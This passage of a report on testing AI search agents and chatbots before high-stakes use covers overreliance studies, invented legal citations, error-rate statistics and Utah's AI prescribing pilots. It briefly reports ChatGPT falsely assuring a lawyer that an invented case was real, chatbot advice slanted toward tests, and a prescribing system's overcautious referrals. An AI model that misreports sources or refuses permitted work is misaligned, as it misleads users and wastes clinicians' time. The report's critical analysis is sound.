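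However, combining all 36 answers to each question still left out a quarter of the studies. The missing studies tended to be small, and each doubling of a study's sample size raised its odds of appearing by 50%. A reader who sees only the large trials can't tell whether the small ones disagree, even though large trials are usually better evidence. The user's role mattered less than the choice of chatbot. Answers to researchers included 42.8% of the studies and answers to patients included 36.1%, although both had asked for the same thing.

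### Search tools in law

Evidence about legal tools is older. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) reports 2024 tests of commercial research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search databases of cases and legislation instead of the open web. Depending on the product, between 17% and 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. These rates were lower than for GPT-4 without search, but far higher than some vendors' claims at the time implied. The products have since changed, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current versions.

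The nearest evidence on use by the public comes from 2025, when the UK organisation Which? tested AI tools on consumer rights. Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT said that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Schengen states, which isn't true for people who don't need a visa. Which? gave its highest score to Perplexity and its second-lowest to ChatGPT, even though almost half of the AI users in its survey used ChatGPT.

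The Open Data Institute (ODI), a UK research organisation, found a similar problem when it asked models about public services. Accuracy varied widely, with a "long tail" of bad answers, which ODI argues makes the models unreliable for subjects such as capital gains tax. It is unclear whether the models could search, so the result may be weak evidence about search agents.

### Do people decide better with AI help?

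An accurate answer helps only if the person asks the right question and acts on the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, then named possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance.

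Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Could it search the web? | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
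|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | No | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | Yes | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All four groups chose the correct next step about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

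Success fell at two stages. First, people left out information during the conversation. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, people had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 conditions, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

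Command R+, which could search, did best in conversation, but its users did no better in the end, so search didn't solve the problem. One model from 2024 is weak evidence about today's agents, which search far more thoroughly and might ask better questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully or less clearly.

The result is still a reason for caution about tests without people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Its scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. DiscoBench's simulated users may be similarly unrealistic.

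### When help works, and when it misleads

Other randomised studies give more favourable results, but it is unclear whether the systems they tested could search, so they are evidence only about how people use AI advice.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed a small set of written cases. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which details matter and can recognise a plausible answer, which may be why they gained so much more than the public did. With so few cases, the size of the gain depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

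Even experts can trust a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors chose an answer to each of 16 questions, saw what the model Llama 4 Scout recommended, then kept or changed their choice. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on wrong advice. They weren't allowed to consult other sources, so the study can't show whether they would have caught the errors by checking.

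Researchers can measure overreliance by asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice. Suppose a doctor first gets 60 of 100 cases right. The advice then leads her to correct 20 of her 40 mistakes, but also to change six right answers to wrong ones, so her score rises to 74. A study that compared only average scores would report a 14-point gain and miss the six cases in which the advice made her decision worse. If those six included the most dangerous cases, the advice could do more harm than good despite the higher score.

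Chatbots can also change decisions without anyone knowing whether the new decisions are better. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital. A randomly chosen half of certain doctors' patients could use a chatbot before their visit. Access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If it affected only those patients, it lowered their prescription rate by about 27 points and raised their testing rate by about 16.

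These changes followed the slant of the advice. The chatbot usually warned about side effects or other risks when it mentioned medicines, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this reflects developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary test. The hospital's patients didn't return more often within two weeks, which is mildly reassuring, but some of the avoided prescriptions may have been necessary, and the experiment can't show how many. An audit that checked each of the chatbot's statements for accuracy would probably miss this kind of slant, because every warning could be true.

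Through its health app, Google offered 5,960 US adults a study of chatbots that help people prepare for medical visits. According to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people who used the more structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated the structured versions' conversations as more comprehensive than the basic chatbot's and about as safe. The study didn't measure whether the visits led to better decisions.

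### Do people open the citations?

Citations could limit overreliance if people used them, but they rarely do. Chapekis and Lieb of the Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to Google results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

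The gap between 8% and 15% could partly reflect the kinds of search that trigger a summary. Xu and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment that avoids this problem. In it, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without improving user satisfaction.

It is often sensible not to click on citations, for instance when someone only wants a train time. Not clicking is riskier when the citations themselves make people trust the answer. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted answers more when they included citations, but found in their own data that answers with citations were no more accurate. Long reports are even harder to check. At two minutes per citation, the nursery would need two hours to check the 60 citations in its report.

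### Invented references in professional work

Some professionals have failed in their duty to check their sources. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The lawyer who used ChatGPT said he had taken it for a kind of search engine, but it couldn't search the web at the time. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. He could have discovered the problem in minutes by looking the case up in a legal database.

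In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government. An academic had noticed references to papers that don't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that the work had involved GPT-4o, but this doesn't establish whether the model invented the references or had access to web search.

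An agent that actually searches is less likely to invent a case, since it can cite pages it has opened. Its typical citation error is harder to spot, because the page exists but doesn't say what the agent claims. Checking that each reference exists would have caught the errors in both of these incidents, but it wouldn't catch this kind of error. We also can't use such incidents to estimate how common citation errors are, because we hear only about the ones someone noticed.

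### Testing the agent with the people who will use it

The tenants' advice service could run a small version of these studies before it gives advisers an agent. It would choose past cases with known outcomes, including some that the agent gets wrong, and randomly assign each adviser to work with or without the agent. Advisers without the agent should use their usual websites and handbooks, as Bean and colleagues' control group did, so that the trial compares the agent with current practice.

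Advisers with the agent should record an answer before they see its advice and another afterwards, so that the service can count the mistakes the agent corrects and those it causes. The service should also record which citations they open. It would need about 290 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 70% to 80%. A smaller trial could still reveal a serious problem, such as advisers accepting most of the agent's wrong answers.

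If tenants will use the agent directly, the service has to test it with tenants, because they may leave out details that an adviser would include.

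## How much evidence is enough before a high-stakes deployment?

Suppose the tenants' advice service tests its agent on 165 questions, the number in GAIA's public set, and finds no serious errors. An agent that makes a serious error on one question in 100 would still have a 19% chance of passing this test. If the service then used that agent to answer 1,000 questions a month, about ten of the answers would contain serious errors.

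How much evidence is needed before deployment depends mainly on how much harm an error could do. A few hundred clean cases can justify using an agent where errors are mild and easy to correct. But no practical amount of testing can show that an error happens less than once in a million cases, so an organisation has to guard against the agent's worst errors by restricting what it may do or by having people check it. The organisation can gather further evidence by releasing the agent in stages, as Utah is doing with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments.

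### The rule of three

Suppose each case has the same probability p of a serious error, and errors in different cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because a clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

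When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 165 clean cases, the bound is 3/165, or about 1.8%. To show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the service needs about 3,000 clean cases, and more if any errors occur:

| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
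| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

The service should choose the number of cases in advance. If it kept adding cases until the figures looked good enough, the bound would no longer hold.

An agent's error rate has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would complete 3,000 cases without an error only 5% of the time. With an error rate of one in 10,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

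### Why the real bound is usually weaker

Test cases are often related. Suppose the 3,000 cases are 300 questions, each worded ten ways. If an agent that fails on one wording always fails on the other nine, the test contains only 300 independent cases, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

Most tests fall in between. A common approximation counts n cases in groups of m as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 3,000 cases count as about 810, so the bound is 0.37%. In AGENTEVAL, Gao keeps repeated runs and variants of a task separate from independent tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, has published statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and how much each source of variation matters. These methods help an evaluator state the uncertainty correctly, but they can't make up for kinds of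 question the test left out.

Graders also miss errors. If a grader catches only a share d of serious errors, a test of n cases in which it flags none gives an upper bound of about 3/(nd) on the serious-error rate. A grader that catches half of them therefore doubles the bound. LLM judges can perform this poorly on errors that no criterion describes. If a grader can never recognise a kind of error, such as a missing recall notice, extra cases provide no evidence about how often it occurs.

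Finally, the bound applies only to the agent and the web as they were during the test. The developer may update the model, the search company may change its rankings, and Parliament may change the law. Gao separates whether an old result was right from whether it still supports a conclusion. AGENTEVAL keeps old results on record but leaves a result out of current reports if the test versions or evidence it depends on no longer match.

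### What testing alone can't show

Engineers faced this problem before AI agents existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for some aircraft systems. In their analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing assigns a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to it running for a further time t without failing.

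Setting t equal to t₀ gives 50%. An even chance of another billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. If we count cases instead of hours, then after 500 clean cases the advice service has an even chance of handling the next 500 without failure, and about a 9% chance of handling the next 5,000 without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini found that other kinds of evidence help less than engineers might hope. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For example, if a developer's first eight models met a standard, the ninth would have a 90% chance of meeting it too. Even that holds only if the ninth is similar to the others, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software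 are.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the most common faults tend to show up first. In tests of one command and control system, increasing the total running time almost twelvefold raised the estimated average time to the next failure less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free tests from before the fix are weaker evidence that the changed system is reliable.

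Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected two opposite conclusions that critics had drawn from this argument. Some engineers said that nobody could put a meaningful probability on design faults, so regulators should stop asking for one. Others used the argument to defend certifying aircraft software without proof that it met the target. Littlewood and Strigini still thought probability was the natural way to express doubt about a system, even when it gave little reason for confidence. They also denied having proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and the evidence available. By 2011 cheaper computing allowed much longer tests, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the test software and the way it marked results. Evaluators who use LLM judges to grade thousands of answers have the same problem.

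A more constructive response is to design the system so that it needs less testing, as *Design for Validation* proposes for aircraft electronics. Similarly, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes pairing a complex component with one so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex component fails in a share p of cases, and q is the probability that the simple one contains any fault, the chance that both fail in a given case is at most about pq. Testing can establish a modest value of p, and careful inspection can make q small. For example, software that blocks any drug outside a short approved list is simple enough to inspect completely, even if nobody can fully inspect the AI that chooses from the list.

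### Setting limits before testing

The advice service should first define which tasks the agent will handle, such as answering questions about renting in England, and which it must leave to an adviser. It should then set a limit for each kind of error based on the harm that error would do. Doing well on one limit should not make up for breaking another, which is also why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score.

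Here are some possible limits for a service that answers 12,000 questions a year:

| Error | Highest acceptable rate | Clean cases needed | Errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to an out-of-date form | 1 in 20 | 60 | 600 |
| Gives a wrong date, but the tenant can still put things right | 1 in 200 | 600 | 60 |
| Leads a tenant to give up a home they could have kept | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.2 |

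The service can't test 30,000 cases before launch, since that would take two and a half years of questions. It can reduce the number by concentrating on questions where the worst error is possible. If those are only the 5% of questions that concern eviction, the agent must make that error in fewer than one in 500 of them. Showing this takes 1,500 cases without such an error, which is still a lot for most advice services.

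A better solution is to use a filter to detect eviction questions and send them all to an adviser. Suppose the agent would make the worst error on 1% of eviction questions, and the filter misses 1% of them. If the two failures are independent, the worst error occurs on one in 200,000 questions (5% × 1% × 1%). But they may not be independent, because a vague message such as "he says I've got until the tenth" could both get past the filter and cause the agent's error. If both fail on exactly the same messages, the rate is one in 2,000, five times the limit. Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The service could avoid much of this problem by asking every tenant to tick a box if they have received a notice to leave.

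### From past questions to live ones

The next step is to test the agent on real questions from the service's records. The 200 past requests that showed the mix of questions can be used again here, and will also expose common faults. However, even if the agent made no errors on all 200, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.5%, three times the limit of one in 200 for wrong dates.

The service could then have the agent answer every new question for three months, while advisers reply to tenants as usual without seeing its answers. This would test the agent on about 3,000 cases under current law, with the live web and the real mix of requests. When the agent and the first adviser disagree, a second adviser should decide who was right. The second adviser should also check a random sample of the answers on which they agree, because both could have relied on the same outdated guide.

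To learn how people will respond to the agent's answers, which a silent run can't show, the service has to release the agent with an adviser approving every answer before the tenant sees it. In some cases the adviser should still answer first, because people often accept wrong advice from AI. The service should start to reduce the review only when the results meet limits set in advance.

### Utah's acne pilot

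Utah's pilot follows much of this pattern. In October 2026, the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system, which isn't a search agent, chooses from a set of preapproved treatments. It can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

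ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages. The last column shows what the rule of three would imply if reviewers found no errors.

| Stage | Review | 95% upper bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 3% after 100 cases |
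| Up to 500 patients | The system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards | 0.6% after 500 cases |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | Depends on the number in the sample |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes slightly different arrangements, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews in the third. To move to the next stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing.

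Setting these conditions before launch is sensible, but they could miss rare harms. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of causing no such harm among 100 patients, and a 61% chance among 500. The upper bound of 0.6% after 500 cases without serious harm doesn't rule out a rate of one patient in 200. Some harms may also take longer to appear than the minimum lengths of the first two stages, four and eight weeks.

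The agreement test is not very precise either. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system passes, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. The test also measures agreement with physicians, who can be wrong.

Even so, these 500 cases are probably reasonable evidence for prescribing mild acne creams, because the limits on what the system can prescribe also limit the harm it can do. They would be far too few for blood thinners. An agent that gives open-ended advice has no list of permitted answers, so the advice service would need more evidence than Nolla, or tighter restrictions on the questions its agent answers.

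The third stage can be slow to reveal a problem. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets one in 200 wrong, a random sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including an error. Finding the first error would take two months on average, and by then about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but a patient whose rash was mistaken for acne may never report one.

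### How to count agreement

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations before the pilot. Such figures call for caution, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. Before launching a system that renews existing prescriptions, Doctronic claimed it matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that, in use, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's decisions to renew. The figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review.

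According to Human Progress, that second figure counts a case as agreement if at least one of two physicians agreed with the system. Adding another physician can raise this figure but not lower it. Doctronic's system would fail Nolla's 95% test by the first method and pass it by the second. An organisation that sets a threshold for agreement must therefore also specify how to count it.

Doctronic's review rules also differ from Nolla's. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, then about 10% of the rest, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they find no errors in those 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. Counting each class separately is a good idea, because a clean record on blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about antidepressants.

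### What human review costs and misses

If an adviser takes six minutes to check each answer, 1,000 questions a month will take 100 hours. Let e be the agent's rate of serious errors, d the share that the adviser catches, L the cost of the harm from one error, and c the cost of checking one answer. Review is worth its cost when

edL > c.

Suppose a check costs £4, the adviser catches 80% of serious errors, and the agent makes one in every 100 answers. Review is then worthwhile if an error does more than £500 of harm. If the agent makes only one in every 1,000 answers, the threshold rises to £5,000. At that rate, the service might reasonably stop checking every answer about forms, but it should still check answers that could lead to a tenant losing their home, which does far more than £5,000 of harm to most tenants. It should also use the upper bound on the error rate e, not the observed rate,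 because a test that found no errors would otherwise imply that review is never worthwhile.

If the agent makes serious errors in 2% of its answers and advisers catch 80% of those errors in review, 0.4% of answers still reach tenants with a serious error. The service can measure the share that advisers catch by adding answers with known errors to the review queue, with a safeguard that stops those answers from reaching tenants. It should repeat this test as the agent improves, because advisers may pay less attention when they rarely find anything wrong.

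A cautious agent also creates unnecessary work. Doctronic's system passed 28% of requests to a physician, who judged 31% of those referrals (almost 9% of all requests) overly cautious. These extra referrals are a reasonable safety measure for a new system, but they reduce the time it saves.

### The cost of waiting

Withholding an imperfect agent can also do harm. Suppose advisers make serious errors on 4% of questions, and the agent would make them on 2% without review. If the service waited a year for the agent to meet the limit of one in 200, tenants would receive 240 more serious errors than if it had used the agent immediately. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients.

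The service would need evidence that the agent is better than its advisers. If it already knew the advisers' error rate, testing the agent on about 480 cases would give it an 80% chance of showing that the agent's rate is lower. Showing that the agent is better is much easier than proving that an error is extremely rare, and for most uses it is more relevant.

For some people the alternative is a long wait. Medical Economics (2026) notes that Doctronic cites a survey in which new patients in large US cities waited an average of about 26 days to see a physician. Doctronic has an interest in emphasising such delays, but they are a real problem.

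Average error rates aren't enough to decide whether to deploy, though. An agent that misreads a new law may mislead everyone who asks about it, while a human adviser who makes the same mistake misleads only her own clients. John Whyte of the American Medical Association made a related argument about Doctronic, that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. The agent's errors may also affect different people than an adviser's would, such as tenants who write poor English. Releasing the agent in stages reduces the harm caused by waiting while limiting how many people the same mistake can reach.

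### Monitoring, retesting and withdrawal

After launch, the service should keep checking a random sample of answers. Suppose it checks 100 a month and investigates whenever it finds three or more serious errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the service will have about one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the service will have a 58% chance of detecting the increase in any one month. A larger sample would detect the change sooner. The service should also follow up on complaints and cases where a tenant lost a home, because rare, severe errors are unlikely to appear in a sample of 100.

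Official guidance on monitoring is still limited. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. The report divides monitoring into six areas, which RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The monthly sample mainly covers functionality. Checking whether advisers still open the citations would fall under human factors.

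When the service changes its model, search tool or instructions, it needs to test again, but it can reuse its 3,000 stored questions. It can run the old and new versions on them and look first at the answers that differ. If only 50 differ, an adviser can check them all in a few hours. The adviser should also check some of the unchanged answers, because the law may have changed and both versions may still give the old rule. As with repeated audits, the service should add some new questions each time.

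The service must also decide in advance when to withdraw the agent. One intolerable error in the first 1,000 questions would justify suspending the agent for that kind of question until the service finds the cause. It wouldn't prove that the error rate exceeds one in 10,000, because an agent exactly at that limit would have almost a 10% chance of making at least one such error in 1,000 questions. The service could also suspend the agent if it breaks any of the limits or after an unannounced model update. Withdrawal is practical only if advisers can still do the work without the agent.

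Utah's scheme includes termination triggers and requires companies to report safety data (HIT Consultant, 2026), but people can still disagree about whether the evidence justifies stopping. The state's medical licensing board urged officials to shut down Doctronic's pilot (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*). The officials replied in April 2026 that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly and consult practising specialists. ICT&health later reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because people don't report every harm and physicians were checking every prescription in the first phase.

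Success can also lead an organisation to use a system for more than the evidence supports. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns about this "scope creep". The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) guards against it by limiting Nolla to the services in its proposal unless all parties sign an amendment. It also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. The advice service could likewise treat each new subject, such as mortgages, as a new deployment with its own limits and tests.

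### NIST guidance and the EU AI Act

NIST's guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns how to measure performance, so an organisation still has to choose its own limits. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, that concentrates on what models can do. In its comments, Princeton University called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and urged NIST to make reliability a main objective. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, excludes agent evaluations and red-teaming from its July guide, but says many of the guide's practices also apply to agents. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. It begins with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on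 Blind Test*, so it won't help much with search agents yet.

The EU's AI Act does impose duties, but the EU has postponed many of those that matter most here. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version from October 2026, gives the revised dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
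| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), postponing the high-risk duties did not change their content, which includes risk management, data governance and human oversight.

Whether a search agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. Annex III covers agents that help judges research the law or help public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. It probably doesn't cover an advice service in Dublin that only answers tenants' questions, even though a wrong answer could lead to someone losing their home. Mills notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026) that an organisation can also take on a developer's duties by adapting a general product for a high-risk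 use. A council that bought an ordinary search agent and used it to assess benefit claims could take on these duties.

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify an error rate. Technical standards should provide more detail, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gave the EU more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. For now, an organisation that wants to use a search agent for high-stakes work has to set its own error limits and be able to defend them.
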